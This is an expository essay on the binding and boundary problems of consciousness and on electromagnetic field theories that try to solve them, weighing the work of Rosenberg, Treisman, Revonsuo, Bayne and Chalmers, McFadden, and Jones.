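# Do electromagnetic fields solve the phenomenal binding and boundary problems?

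## What are the binding problem and the boundary problem?

The binding problem is how activity in many separate places in a brain gives rise to one conscious experience. The boundary problem is why that experience includes just what it does, and no more or less of the world. Philosophers and neuroscientists have written a great deal about the first problem and very little about the second. Some theorists think the electromagnetic field that the brain's currents produce could solve both. They hold a field theory of consciousness, in which experience is that field, or the field carries it, and nerve cells alone are not enough.

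### One moment in a garden

A woman sits in a garden and looks at a blue chair. She smells cut grass, and her back hurts. *Don't forget the boundary problem!* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2023) uses a similar moment to separate two puzzles that are both called binding. One is feature binding. Different groups of cells respond to the chair's colour, outline and position, and the brain has to assign the blue to the chair and not to the lawn. Experimenters can measure feature binding because people sometimes report a colour on the wrong object.

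The other puzzle is why everything she experiences at one moment is part of a single experience with one subject. The chair, the smell and the pain are unrelated, and no task requires her to combine them, yet she experiences them together. Philosophers call this phenomenal unity, or phenomenal binding, and explaining it is the binding problem that field theorists set out to solve.

Anatomy does not help explain this togetherness. Signals from the eye, the nose and the back go to different regions, and nobody has found a place where they all meet. If there were such a place, it would consist of many cells, and the same question would arise about them. The psychologist William James gave the problem its best-known form in 1890, in a passage that opens the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg's *Causality and the Combination Problem* (2012). James imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word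 sentence. However tightly the men are packed together, there is no thought of the whole sentence anywhere. James added that if a hundred feelings did produce a feeling of the whole, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling, a new fact that nobody could have deduced from the other hundred.

Rosenberg had earlier presented the matter as a paradox in his doctoral dissertation, *A Place for Consciousness* (1997). A brain is a composite of parts, which have parts of their own, and each could exist without the rest. But the elements of an experience seem to come into being together, each depending on the whole. So one system appears to be both composite and not composite. In *Digital Sentience*, an essay on whether computers could have experiences, Gómez-Emilsson illustrates this dependence by saying that a patch of blue in a visual field that also contains yellow is different from blue alone.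 That is plausible for neighbouring colours but less obvious for the garden, where the backache might feel the same with the chair gone. The paradox therefore relies on a strong reading of unity. A person could accept that the three experiences occur together without accepting that each depends on the others.

### Why the joining has to stop

Her experience also does not include the toothache of the man beside her, or most of what her own brain is doing at that moment. Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, saw a puzzle here, in a paragraph that Gómez-Emilsson and Percy quote. Cells make up organs, organs make up a body, and bodies make up a state. He asked why unified self-consciousness appears "precisely at this intermediate level", the level of the body, and not in the cell, the organ or the state.

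Schrödinger was also drawn to an answer that removes the boundary between minds. The Marginalian's *What Makes You You Makes the Universe* (2026) reprints passages from *My View of the World* in which he asks what entitles anyone to insist on the difference between himself and his brother when what is objectively there is the same. His answer, close to the Hindu philosophy of Vedanta, was that all conscious beings are in a certain sense one. Even if that is true, we still have to explain why the man feels the toothache and the woman does not.

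Rosenberg named this question the boundary problem. He discussed it in a chapter of his dissertation, then in a paper that Gómez-Emilsson and Percy date to 1998, and then in a 2004 book with the same title as the dissertation. Few others have written about it. When Gómez-Emilsson and Percy searched Scopus in March 2023 for papers connected with consciousness, they found 92 on the binding problem and five on the boundary problem, and three of those five were relevant.

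Rosenberg starts with how people ordinarily divide the world into objects. A cell is an individual, but it is also part of an organ, a reproductive system, an organism and a society. Which of these counts as the unit depends on what the biologist wants to know. Experience seems different, because the backache belongs to the woman whatever anyone is studying. Something in nature, independent of anyone's interests, ought therefore to determine where she ends.

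He then tries to show that facts about organisation do not settle it. Imagine a robot fish whose nervous system consists of people at distant relay stations. Each person receives signals and passes them on, doing the job of one part of a real fish's brain. One of them, Edna, is conscious, but it seems possible that the relay network as a whole is not. Since the network has the same organisation as a live fish's brain, the part of that brain that does Edna's job might likewise have experiences while the fish has none. People also generally assume that a brain is conscious and its single cells are not, so by analogy the network could be conscious and Edna a mere component. Rosenberg makes a similar point about the economy of the United States, which stores information, reacts to events and keeps its parts in communication. He doubts that it feels anything but sees no contradiction in supposing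 that it does.

One reply is that consciousness requires the right kind of thinking, which an economy does not do. Rosenberg answers that simple feeling might exist without thought, and that nobody has shown this to be incoherent. Panpsychists hold this view, taking experience to be a basic feature of nature, present even in very simple things. Rosenberg's thought experiments show only that a person could know all about the organisation of a fish or an economy and still wonder where the subjects are. Functionalists hold that having a mind depends on what a system's parts do and how they are organised. They will say that the person wonders because they don't know which kind of organisation matters, but they must then specify that kind themselves.

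A theory of binding can make the units of experience too small or too large. If the only natural units are the fields of single particles, there may be brief feelings at that scale but no human minds. If unity extends wherever things interact, it doesn't stop at the skull, because brains interact with bodies, bodies with rooms, and so on out to the universe. Rosenberg finds the second problem in the work of the philosopher Michael Lockwood, who extended experience along physical interactions without a principle for where it ends. Rosenberg also thinks that David Chalmers's proposal, that experience is one aspect of information, would count every linked portion of a brain as a separate subject, giving each of us an astronomical number of them.

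For this reason, a theory that explains unity by a process of joining must also explain what stops the process. It could use a threshold, defining a mind as a region of dense connections surrounded by weaker ones. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy object that someone has to decide how much weaker the surrounding connections must be, and that any region rich enough to hold a whole garden scene will contain smaller dense regions that are also surrounded by weaker connections. Their objection rules out a threshold justified only by its yielding one mind per head, but not natural thresholds, such as the temperature at which water freezes.

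In his 2012 paper, Rosenberg observed that many things in nature combine. For example, waves meeting on a beach become one wave, and two electric fields add up to a stronger one. He therefore thought combination was easier to explain than boundaries. Gómez-Emilsson similarly argues that someone who thinks the world consists of separate particles has to explain how they come together, while someone who thinks it consists of continuous fields has to explain how those divide into separate minds. A field theorist who claims an advantage on binding must therefore also explain boundaries.

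### Five boundary problems

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy divide the boundary problem into five separate problems. They favour a field theory and compiled the list with a solution in mind, but most of the problems apply to any theory in which many parts form one mind.

| Problem | The question | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard edge | What produces a sharp line between what a person experiences and what she does not? | The woman feels her own backache and nothing of her neighbour's toothache. |
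| Lower levels | Why is there one subject at the scale of a person, and not several smaller ones inside her? | The cells that handle sound work in step with one another, much as larger parts of the brain do. |
| Higher levels | Why does unity not carry on into the larger systems that contain her? | Singers in a choir keep time and respond to each other, yet the choir does not seem to hear the song. |
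| Privacy | What keeps two minds of the same scale apart? | Two people put their heads together, and neither gains the other's thoughts. |
| Time | How does the edge of one moment's experience carry over to the next? | She hears a long note as one note; an anaesthetic interrupts her experience, and afterwards it resumes. |

The hard edge is the most open to doubt, because the evidence for it is introspection. A person falling asleep might say that her awareness thins out at the margins. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that in such cases the contents fade while the edge stays, and that even an occasional sharp edge would need explaining. Gómez-Emilsson also has an argument that doesn't rely on introspection. He argues that if sensation A is in the same experience as B, and B is in the same experience as C, then A and C must be in the same experience too. A fuzzy edge would break this rule,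 so edges must be sharp. But some philosophers have denied that the rule holds for split-brain patients, who have had the main connection between the halves of the brain surgically cut. The argument also leaves room for a different sort of vagueness, where there is no fact about whether a very faint sensation is in the experience at all.

Some panpsychists answer the questions about levels by accepting every candidate. On their view, the sound-processing cells have their own dim experience, the choir may have one too, and people cannot notice either. This view is consistent, but it does not explain why the experience the woman reports is always the one at her own scale. The two questions also need separate answers, because a mechanism like Lockwood's, which binds small experiences into a large one, addresses the problem at the lower levels but makes it worse at the higher ones.

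### The brain's electromagnetic field

An electromagnetic field is a condition of space around electric charges and currents. At every point it has an electric part and a magnetic part, each with a strength and a direction, like the wind. Together they determine the force that would act on a charged particle there. Charges produce electric fields, and moving charges also produce magnetic fields. Fields from different sources add at each point without altering one another, which physicists call superposition.

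Nerve cells produce electromagnetic fields because they work by moving charged atoms, or ions. When a signal reaches a cell, channels open in its outer membrane and ions flow through. Current then runs along the inside of the cell and returns through the salty fluid outside. Usually for some thousandths or hundredths of a second, one end of the cell differs slightly in voltage from the other, and a weak field surrounds the cell. In the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, many of the larger cells stand side by side and point the same way, so their fields add up when thousands of them receive signals together. Where cells point in all directions, their fields mostly cancel.

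Two common techniques measure the brain's electromagnetic activity from outside the head. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record voltage differences, typically some tens of millionths of a volt. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses very sensitive detectors around the head to record the magnetic field, which is more than a hundred million times weaker than the Earth's, so the machine is usually kept in a shielded room. The skull blurs the voltage pattern but barely disturbs the magnetic field. Both methods track changes from one millisecond to the next, but they cannot fully determine the currents inside the brain, because many different arrangements of currents would produce the same readings.

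Nobody disputes that the brain has an electromagnetic field. Most neuroscientists regard it as a by-product of the cells' activity that is useful for recording that activity, but the recordings cannot show whether the field is also conscious. The field is continuous through and between cells, which makes it appealing as a solution to the binding problem. The boundary problem is harder because the field also extends through the skull, which is why MEG can detect it. It weakens steeply with distance but has no outer surface where it ends.

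### What a solution would have to deliver

Gómez-Emilsson requires a boundary to be hard, to have physical effects, to be the same for all observers and to follow from the known laws of physics. Hardness is too contested to require of every theory, so a theorist who thinks the boundary is fuzzy can instead explain why it so often seems sharp. With that exception, a proposed solution has to answer five questions.

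1. What joins the chair, the smell and the backache? The answer must explain why they belong to one experience, which takes more than showing that their causes lie close together or affect each other.
2. What stops the joining? The edge should follow from the theory, without a threshold that somebody has picked to get the right number of minds.
3. Does the edge fall in the right place? It should explain why the woman's experience is at her own scale, keep her apart from her neighbour, and carry over from one moment to the next.
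4. Is the edge frame-invariant, that is, the same for all observers, however they move relative to one another? Whether the backache is part of her experience cannot depend on who is watching.
5. Do the unity and the edge make a difference to what the brain does? People talk about both, and if neither had any effect on nerve cells, the talk would have some other cause and would be no evidence for them.

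## How does feature binding differ from the unity of experience?

Feature binding is a task a brain can do well or badly, and psychologists have studied it for more than forty years, largely by provoking mistakes. A person who mistakenly sees a blue chair on a green lawn as green still has one experience that includes both the chair and the lawn. Researchers disagree about whether a full account of feature binding would also explain the unity of experience.

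### Colours on the wrong letters

The psychologist Anne Treisman called these mistakes illusory conjunctions. *Principles of feature integration in visual perception* (Prinzmetal, 1981) describes how she and Hilary Schmidt produced them in the laboratory. They briefly showed people a row of three coloured letters with black digits on either side. They asked them to report the digits first and then say whether the row had contained a particular target, such as a red N.

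Treisman and Schmidt compared two kinds of display that had no red N. One kind contained an N and a different letter in red, for example a green N, a red X and a blue S. The other contained no red, for example a green N, a brown X and a blue S. With either kind, a person might report a red N because she guessed or mistook green for red, but only with the first could she wrongly combine the red of the X with the shape of the N. People correctly reported a red N on 68% of the displays that had one. They wrongly reported one on 35% of the displays with a red X and 22% of those without. The difference of 13 percentage points roughly measures how often wrongly combining colour and shape led to a false report.

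Prinzmetal then asked twelve people to look for a plus sign in two short strings of circles. Sometimes there was no plus, only a vertical line in one circle and a horizontal line in another. People reported a plus on 22% of these trials when both lines were in the same string and on 15% when they were in different strings, although the lines were equally far apart in both cases. How the visual system groups a scene therefore affects which features it joins. Five of the twelve remarked, without being asked, that they had seen more pluses or lines than they had been told to expect, so some of the errors were probably things they saw rather than guesses.

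Treisman's explanation was that attention binds the features at one place at a time, and that features can be combined wrongly when attention is spread too widely. Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, argue that most reported illusory conjunctions have a simpler cause called crowding, in which things close together away from the centre of gaze interfere with one another. Colours can then switch even if the display stays up for fifteen seconds. Switches also occur between letters on opposite sides of the point a person is looking at, which crowding can't explain. But when Henderson and McClelland studied those, the errors depended on where the target letter stood relative to a digit and hardly at all on where the other letter was, which Treisman's theory does not predict. Illusory conjunctions do occur, but it is less clear that they happen because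 attention is spread too widely.

Brain damage can make such mistakes routine. People with Balint's syndrome, which usually follows damage to the parietal lobes on both sides of the brain, tend to see one object at a time and can't say where it is. UC Davis' *Patient Reveals Clues to How Brain 'Binds' Images Together* describes R.M., a patient whom Treisman, Stacia Friedman-Hill and Lynn Robertson studied after he had two strokes. When they showed him a red X and a yellow O, he said he saw a yellow X. Robertson recalled him saying that a colour was "floating off to one side". *A world unglued*, a review of research on the inability to see several objects at once, reports that R.M. did poorly when he had to read a word in coloured print and ignore a white one. He also had great trouble reporting where things were on a screen, which fits Treisman's idea that the brain uses location to work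 out which features belong together.

### How a brain might join features

One possible mechanism is convergence. Cells that respond to red and cells that respond to vertical lines could both send signals to a cell that fires only for red vertical lines. Such cells exist, and they probably handle many familiar combinations. The main objection is that there are too many combinations for the brain to have a cell for each. Ten properties with ten possible values each give ten billion. Roelfsema (2023), in *Solving the binding problem*, gives the example of a picture of a particular zebra. Some cells may well respond to zebras in general, but probably none responds only to that zebra in that pose, so something else must determine which stripes and edges belong to that zebra.

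Another proposal is that cells responding to the same object fire at the same time, while cells responding to other objects fire at different times. The timing would then give each object its own label. Early support came from recordings in cats, where cells in the visual cortex synchronised more strongly when they responded to one long bar than to two short ones. The synchrony was at gamma frequencies, between about 30 and 80 cycles per second.

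The main objection to synchrony is that it doesn't reach far enough. Roelfsema reports that gamma synchrony disappears between cells more than a few millimetres apart, while the cells that respond to a giraffe's head and legs can be centimetres apart. He also describes a direct test in which monkeys had to attend to one curve and ignore another. Cells responding to the same curve were no more synchronised than cells responding to different curves, and one of the three monkeys showed no synchrony. Slower rhythms may still have some part in binding. At the Vision Sciences Society's 2026 symposium *Reimagining the binding problem(s) for the 21st century*, Ana Chica and colleagues reported that two slower rhythms, alpha and beta, were stronger when people joined colour and shape correctly. They link this to preparation and to filtering out distractions, which would help with the task without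 labelling the objects.

Roelfsema's answer is a version of Treisman's. When a person attends to an object, the cells that respond to its features all fire faster, and this shared increase marks the features as belonging together. The increase spreads gradually from one part of the object to the next. In one experiment, researchers silenced the primary visual cortex of mice just after its first response to an image. The mice could still detect a striped pattern on a plain grey background, but they couldn't pick out a textured figure from a textured background. This is good evidence that later activity helps separate objects from their surroundings, but it doesn't test how the brain assigns a colour to a shape.

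The main objection to explaining binding by attention is that attention marks only one object at a time, yet the woman in the garden seems to see a blue chair and a green lawn at once. Roelfsema replies that cells tuned to familiar combinations bind the features of the other objects. At the same symposium, the philosopher Jake Quilty-Dunn argued that vision joins features in several ways, some of them without attention. If so, each of these proposals could explain part of binding.

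### Whether the brain separates features at all

These proposals assume that the brain first separates features. Scholte and de Haan (2025), in *Beyond binding*, argue that it mostly does not, and that the problem of joining features may arise only from that assumption. Textbooks long described one area of visual cortex as specialised for colour and another for motion. Scholte and de Haan point out that researchers often tested each area for the feature they expected to find there. Later recordings showed that cells and areas respond to many features at once.

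Their own study of more than 300 stroke patients tested eight visual features, including colour, shape, texture and motion. It found no consistent link between trouble with any of these features and damage to a particular brain area, not even between colour and the supposed colour area. The same methods detected the known link between damage to early visual areas and blind regions in the visual field. Famous single cases also involve wider deficits than textbooks suggest. For example, a patient known for total colour blindness after brain damage also had difficulty with objects, faces and textures.

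On their view, the brain learns which features go together in nature, such as the colours and textures of fruit. Illusory conjunctions then arise because experimenters flash arbitrary combinations to which this learning doesn't apply. This explains why we rarely notice such errors in daily life, but chairs come in many colours, so the brain cannot infer a chair's colour from its shape.

In *Feature binding in biological and artificial vision* (2026), a comment on the article, Pieter Roelfsema and Thomas Serre defend the need for binding across separate feature maps. In a reply also called *Beyond binding*, Scholte and de Haan (2026) accept that brain areas specialise but deny that they are isolated from one another. They also agree that attention and feedback are essential when objects overlap, a scene is cluttered, or a task depends on which feature goes with which object. This is a large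 concession, because Treisman and her successors had those situations in mind. The disagreement is now mostly about how often the brain needs this extra processing.

As evidence in this dispute, Scholte and de Haan's 2025 article cites artificial neural networks that recognise objects well without ever separating features. But JohnMark Taylor and Yaoda Xu told the Vision Sciences Society symposium that brains and such networks handle features differently. In people, they could read both colour and form from the activity of nearly every area they examined, but the areas generally carried the two independently, with little information about particular combinations. In the networks, colour and form became more entangled from one layer to the next. Anne Sereno and Zhixian Han reported that networks with separate pathways for what an object is and where it is did better than networks with a single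 pathway, and that the advantage grew with the number of objects. There may therefore be good reasons for a brain to keep some features apart, even though it must join them later.

Networks also make binding errors. Roelfsema asked DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, for a blue zebra and a red giraffe, and it drew a red zebra and a blue giraffe. Huang, Li and colleagues propose more systematic tests in *The Binding Problem in Vision Models*. They built pairs of images that contain the same features in different arrangements. For example, a red square with a blue circle has the same features as a blue square with a red circle, so a network that stored only a list of features could not tell them apart. They also devised a score that estimates how well a network links features into objects. The network's internal activity can be treated as a point in a many-dimensional space, and the score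 is based on the angles between the parts of that space that represent different concepts.

Researchers can run all these tests on a network without assuming that it experiences anything, which is a reason to think that feature binding differs from the unity of experience.

### What it means for experiences to be unified

In *Binding and the Phenomenal Unity of Consciousness*, Revonsuo (1999) argued that scientists had been using one phrase for both feature binding and the unity of experience. He distinguishes stimulus-related binding, which is any brain process that represents the features of an outside object as belonging together, whether consciously or not, from consciousness-related binding, which is whatever produces a unified experience. He credits the neuroscientist John Smythies with making the same distinction a few years earlier. Smythies thought that explaining how the brain represents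 objects raised no special difficulty, but that explaining unified experience was "another matter altogether".

Revonsuo supports the distinction with cases where one kind of binding occurs without the other. Cells in anaesthetised animals can synchronise in response to an object, although the animals presumably experience nothing. In dreams, people see whole objects and characters that are not in front of them.

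Revonsuo and his colleagues also tested whether synchrony accompanies unified experience. Eight people looked at a pattern of random dots in which a three-dimensional shape appears once the eyes align correctly. Electrodes on the scalp picked up stronger activity at about 40 cycles per second in the half-second before they reported seeing the shape. But as they continued to look at the shape, this activity was no stronger than when they saw only dots. Revonsuo concluded that synchrony may help to build a unified percept but doesn't sustain it. The study was small, and scalp electrodes can miss synchrony among small groups of cells, so more local synchrony might still persist while people see the shape.

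Revonsuo's consciousness-related binding still includes both the way a butterfly's colour and shape appear as one thing and the way everything a person experiences belongs to one whole. He thought patients with Balint's syndrome had lost only the ability to locate objects while their features stayed bound, but R.M.'s yellow X does not fit this view. Isolating the unity that concerns field theorists requires a finer division.

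The philosophers Tim Bayne and David Chalmers supplied one in *What Is the Unity of Consciousness?* (2003). Suppose a bell rings while the woman in the garden is looking at the chair and her back hurts. Her experiences can be unified in several ways.

- **Unity of objects:** She experiences the blue and the shape as belonging to one chair. The pain and the sound of the bell are not unified in this way, because they are not features of one thing.
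- **Unity of access:** She can use both pieces of information together, for instance by mentioning the bell and the backache in one sentence.
- **Unity of the subject:** One person has both experiences at the same time.
- **Phenomenal unity:** There is something it is like for her to feel the pain and hear the bell together, so that both are parts of one larger experience.

Access and phenomenal unity usually go together, but Bayne and Chalmers argue that they could separate. Their example is an experiment by the psychologist George Sperling, who flashed a grid of letters for a twentieth of a second. People could report any one row if he signalled which one just after the flash, but not the whole grid. Perhaps they experienced all the letters together but could use only some of them. Critics answer that people may have experienced most of the letters only vaguely, in which case experience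 and access were equally limited.

Unity of the subject is also weaker than phenomenal unity. The fact that one person has two experiences does not by itself show that they are parts of a larger experience. Some philosophers, for example, think split-brain patients are single people with two separate streams of experience. Bayne and Chalmers suspect that all of a person's experiences at one time must be phenomenally unified, but they treat this as a claim that needs defending.

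The following table shows how feature binding and phenomenal unity can come apart.

| | Parts of one experience | Not parts of one experience |
|---|---|---|
| **Joined as features of one object** | The woman sees the blue and the shape of the chair. | A sorting machine correctly records that the square block is red and the round one is blue. |
| **Not joined as features of one object** | The woman feels her backache and hears the bell. | The woman feels her backache and the man beside her feels his toothache. |

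The machine's place in the table depends on the assumption that it has no experience. Most people would accept this for a camera and a few lines of code, but a functionalist might not accept it for a much more elaborate machine. The example of the backache and the bell doesn't depend on this assumption. R.M. may be a similar case, since he described a colour that was separate from its letter but still somewhere in what he saw.

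### Whether a problem remains once features are bound

Even if neuroscientists worked out exactly how the brain assigns blue to the chair, someone who thinks a separate problem remains could answer that this doesn't explain why the woman experiences the backache and the bell together. They could also point to the sorting machine, which assigns features correctly but, we assume, has no experience to be unified.

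The opposite answer is that fuller explanations of binding will remove the remaining problem. Revonsuo lists several kinds of binding besides feature binding, including one that places objects in a single space around the body. The woman feels the pain in her back and hears the bell from beyond the wall, so perhaps their unity consists in the brain placing both on one map. Evidence from brain damage gives this some support. Treccani (2018), in *The Neuropsychology of Feature Binding and Conscious Perception*, argues that feature binding, attention to places and the coding of location are all critically involved in conscious vision. When brain damage disrupts these processes, people can lose awareness of things their eyes still register.

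A functionalist might extend the idea beyond space and say that the pain and the sound are unified because together they can guide what the woman says, remembers and does. If unity is nothing more than this, explaining how the brain combines information would fully explain unity.

The shared map is not enough by itself to unify experience. The woman can experience a sudden worry about money along with the bell, even though the worry has no location in the garden. Two people can also have accurate maps of the same garden without sharing an experience. Treccani's argument, even if correct, would show only that conscious vision depends on binding, not that binding fully explains it. The functionalist's answer is harder to dismiss. Most people feel that experiencing two things together is more than being able to use them together, but that feeling is not an argument against functionalism, and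 Sperling's letters don't settle the matter.

So solving feature binding would not automatically explain phenomenal unity, though some other account of how the brain organises information might. A field theorist who wants to show that a field is needed also has to argue against that possibility.

Field theorists aim to explain phenomenal unity, and a field is better suited to explaining this than feature binding. A field's continuity does not determine which features are paired. When R.M. looked at a red X and a yellow O, the electromagnetic field in his brain was as continuous as anyone else's, and it ran through the cells responding to both colours and both letters. Something more specific has to determine that yellow goes with the O. The unity of the backache and the bell does not depend on pairing features correctly, so a single field extending through the whole brain looks most promising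 as an explanation for cases of this kind.

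## Why do field theorists think the brain's electromagnetic field explains unity?

Field theorists argue that the brain's electromagnetic field is a better candidate for a unified experience than the separate nerve cells that produce it, because the field is continuous.

In *Carving Nature at its Joints* (2023), the biologist Johnjoe McFadden traces field theories of consciousness to Wolfgang Köhler, a founder of Gestalt psychology, who thought that the wholes people perceive correspond to fields in the brain. The philosopher Karl Popper and the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet later proposed that a field unifies consciousness, but neither identified it with a field known to physics. In separate books in 2000, McFadden and Susan Pockett, of the University of Auckland, identified it with the brain's electromagnetic field.

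### The argument step by step

1. The woman in the garden sees the chair, hears the bell and feels her backache in a single experience.
2. Whatever physical thing is that experience, or carries it, must itself be a single thing that includes all those parts at the same moment.
3. Nerve cells are separate things that signal to one another in sequence, so they do not meet this requirement.
4. The electromagnetic field they jointly produce is one continuous thing that reflects all of them at once.
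5. The field is therefore a better candidate for her experience than the cells are.

The requirement that a unified experience have a unified physical basis links the claim about experience to the claims about the brain. In *A new variant of the electromagnetic field theory of consciousness*, Strupp (2024) states a strong version of this requirement, that phenomenal consciousness could arise only through real physical integration in space. A functionalist would reject this. A film can show one unbroken journey even though its data are scattered across a disk, and perhaps scattered activity in a brain can likewise produce a unified experience.

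Jones and Hunt (2023), in *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia*, support the claim about nerve cells with evidence from vision. They argue that the circuits for colour and shape have few direct connections and do not meet in any central visual area, and that feedback from higher areas does not link the two at every point of an image. This evidence relies on the textbook picture of separate feature pathways, which Scholte and de Haan dispute. But the argument does not depend on that picture, because even in a densely connected brain, each cell has its own voltage and firing rate, and signals take time to pass between cells.

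### Integration in time and in space

McFadden relies most on the contrast between cells and fields to support his conscious electromagnetic information (cemi) field theory. McFadden (2020), in *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*, starts from the physicist Rolf Landauer's principle that information is physical. If so, integrated information must exist in something physically integrated, and McFadden thinks neither a computer nor a network of nerve cells qualifies.

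McFadden adapts an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who imagined a visitor touring Oxford's colleges and library and then asking where the university was. In his version, the university's offices combine application forms, exam results and academics' opinions into an offer of a place. The offer depends on all of these, but they never come together in one physical thing. Instead, one event leads to another, which McFadden calls integration in time.

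A computer's AND gate works in the same way. It outputs a 1 if both its inputs are 1, and otherwise a 0. You can't tell from a 0 which of the other three input combinations produced it, and the inputs may have changed by the time the output appears. McFadden then imagines a program that recognises photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. By the time it outputs her name, its first gates may already be processing the next picture.

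Some nerve cells respond to Jennifer Aniston's face. But such a cell has only one firing rate, which cannot encode all the details a person sees, such as the colour of her eyes and the shape of her nose. A large group of cells could represent these details between them, but McFadden argues that the cells in such a group are no more physically united than Oxford's colleges. They are connected, but so are cells throughout the body, and he argues that if connection were enough, we would be aware of all the information in our bodies.

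The contributions of many charges, by contrast, are present together at any point in an electromagnetic field, which McFadden calls integration in space. One of his examples is a magnet with iron filings scattered over it. A computer would work out the final pattern step by step, while the magnet's field acts on all the filings at once. His other example is that a thousand people in different places can watch the same television programme on their phones, because the signal from one transmitter is available in all those places.

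These examples give McFadden's argument less support than it needs. Each filing responds only to the field at its own location, so none responds to the whole pattern. The phones can all show the same programme because the transmitter sends the same signal everywhere, but the brain's field differs from place to place. McFadden estimates that the field of a single firing cell reaches only about 0.08 millimetres, a range that includes at most about 200 cells.

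His contrast also holds cells to a stricter standard of simultaneity than experience seems to require. *The Conscious Electromagnetic Information (Cemi) Field Theory* (McFadden, 2002) cites estimates that people generally perceive events within 75 to 100 milliseconds of each other as simultaneous. Neighbouring cells can exchange signals several times in that period, so signalling in sequence may be fast enough for everything we experience as one moment.

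In an earlier chapter, *The CEMI Field Theory*, McFadden gave a bolder reason for thinking the field is unified. He compared it to a photon, a particle of light. He argued that no time passes for something travelling at the speed of light, so all the field's information is together in "a single dimensionless point". But relativity does not define a frame of reference for light in which this would be true, and the slowly changing field around nerve cells is not a travelling photon.

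### Why it matters that cells fire together

If a field combines information by adding contributions, those contributions must be present at the same time. McFadden illustrates this with an AND gate made from two transmitters and a receiver. The receiver can be anywhere the two fields overlap, but it responds only when both transmitters are on. He therefore predicts that consciousness correlates with synchronous firing, and not simply with how fast neurons fire.

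Synchrony also makes the field much stronger. Suppose that *N* cells each produce an oscillating field of size 1 at some point, all with the same frequency and direction. If they are in step, their peaks coincide and the total has size *N*. If they are out of step, the size *A* of the total depends on the differences in timing, or phase, between every pair of cells:

*A*² = *N* + 2 × (the sum, over all pairs, of the cosine of their phase difference)

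Pairs nearly in step add to the total, and pairs nearly opposite subtract from it. When the phases are random, their contributions average out to zero, so the average of *A*² is *N* and the typical size of the total is about the square root of *N*.

If 10,000 cells each contribute one unit, their combined field is 10,000 units when they are synchronised and about 100 when their timing is random. So 100 synchronised cells contribute about as much as 9,900 unsynchronised ones. Real cells differ in strength, distance and direction, which changes the numbers, but a small synchronised group can still dominate a field that many other cells help to produce.

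McFadden thinks only field theories give synchrony an essential role, because a cell sends its targets the same signal whether or not its neighbours fire at the same time. But a target cell is more likely to fire when several signals arrive together, so timing also matters in ordinary circuits. McFadden acknowledges this but sees no obvious reason why conscious processing should need such coincidences more than unconscious processing does.

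McFadden supports his prediction with an experiment in which monkeys pulled a lever when a target disappeared from view. In two early visual areas, the firing of cells did not track what the monkeys perceived, but slower changes in the local electric field did. This is evidence that firing rates alone do not capture all the brain activity that tracks perception. But the currents that produce the field changed too, so the experiment does not show that the field itself is responsible. Revonsuo's small study is less favourable to McFadden, because the extra synchrony did not last while people looked at the hidden shape.

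Synchrony can also be strong when consciousness is absent, as in some epileptic seizures. McFadden explains this by saying that the field then contains almost no information about the outside world. This is reasonable, but it means that a strong and continuous field is not enough for consciousness.

Synchrony makes the field of 10,000 cells stronger but no more continuous. If continuity unifies experience, synchrony must therefore have some other role. In McFadden's theory, it helps determine which information is strong enough to affect nerve cells and eventually what a person says or does. This requires fields to influence firing, for which there is some experimental evidence.

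### A field produced by the thalamus

Ward and Guevara (2022), in *Qualia and Phenomenal Consciousness Arise From the Information Structure*, rely more on the physics of the field. Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, determine the field from its sources, which are charges and currents. Ward and Guevara infer that the field contains all the information in its sources. They also argue that the field is more integrated than the sources, because the fields of even unconnected cells add together almost instantly.

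Suppose one point receives 60% of cell A's field and 40% of cell B's, while a nearby point receives half of each. If A's strength is 10 and B's is 2, the totals at the two points are 6.8 and 6. If the strengths are swapped, the totals are 5.2 and 6. Comparing the two points shows which cell is stronger, but the second total is the same either way. So the field may contain all the information in its sources, but much of that information lies in differences between places, and is spread over the field much as it was spread over the cells.

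Ward and Guevara locate the conscious field in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex, and they favour one part of it, the dorso-medial nucleus. On their view, the cortex identifies what is in the scene and the thalamus receives the results. They reject the field of the whole brain, which would seem to be the obvious candidate if adding fields were enough to unify experience, because people are unaware of most of what their brains do. A person sees a chair, for example, but is unaware of how her brain processed the signals from her eyes.

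Much of their evidence comes from anaesthesia and brain damage. The thalamus is involved in the action of all common general anaesthetics. Karen Ann Quinlan spent years unresponsive, though awake at times. After her death, her cortex was found to be largely intact but her thalamus badly damaged. In research that Ward and Guevara cite, losing 30% or more of the cells in the thalamus's dorso-medial nucleus was always associated with this condition. The nucleus also receives signals from nearly all of the cortex.

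This is good evidence that the thalamus matters for consciousness, but an explanation based on nerve cells fits it equally well, because damage to the thalamus disrupts its connections as well as its field. And if nerve fibres bring the results of the brain's work to one small region, they have done much of the gathering before the field combines anything. Ward and Guevara admit that a field that mixes throughout the brain is in tension with one central conscious field, and that they have no quantitative way to resolve this. They distinguish the conscious field from its surroundings partly by its content.

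### What the field is in itself

Jones (2016), in *Neuroelectrical Approaches to Binding Problems*, separates an easy binding problem from a hard one. The easy problem is how the brain unifies its processes. It includes feature binding, which Jones attributes to fields that reach across neighbouring cells in the brain's maps of the visual scene. The hard problem is how unity among brain processes produces a unified experience.

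Jones's answer to the hard problem relies on an idea from Bertrand Russell. Physics describes an electric field by the force it would exert on a charge, but doesn't describe what the field is in itself. Jones proposes that it is experience. On this view, when the woman's back hurts, her pain is the inner nature of a field in her brain, and an EEG detects only the pain's outward effects. The field's continuity is also the continuity of her experience, so Jones does not have to explain how one produces the other.

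The premise that does the work here is therefore the one about what a unified experience requires. Jones meets it by identifying the field with the experience. He also disagrees with McFadden about which aspect of the field is conscious. For Jones it is the energy and not the information, and the experience is fullest where local fields are strongest, along active circuits. He lists five conditions that favour a strong, unified experience:

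- the circuits are highly interconnected;
- their cells fire in synchrony;
- many cells fire rapidly, so that the field does not lapse;
- the cells are densely packed and aligned;
- feedback loops keep the activity going.

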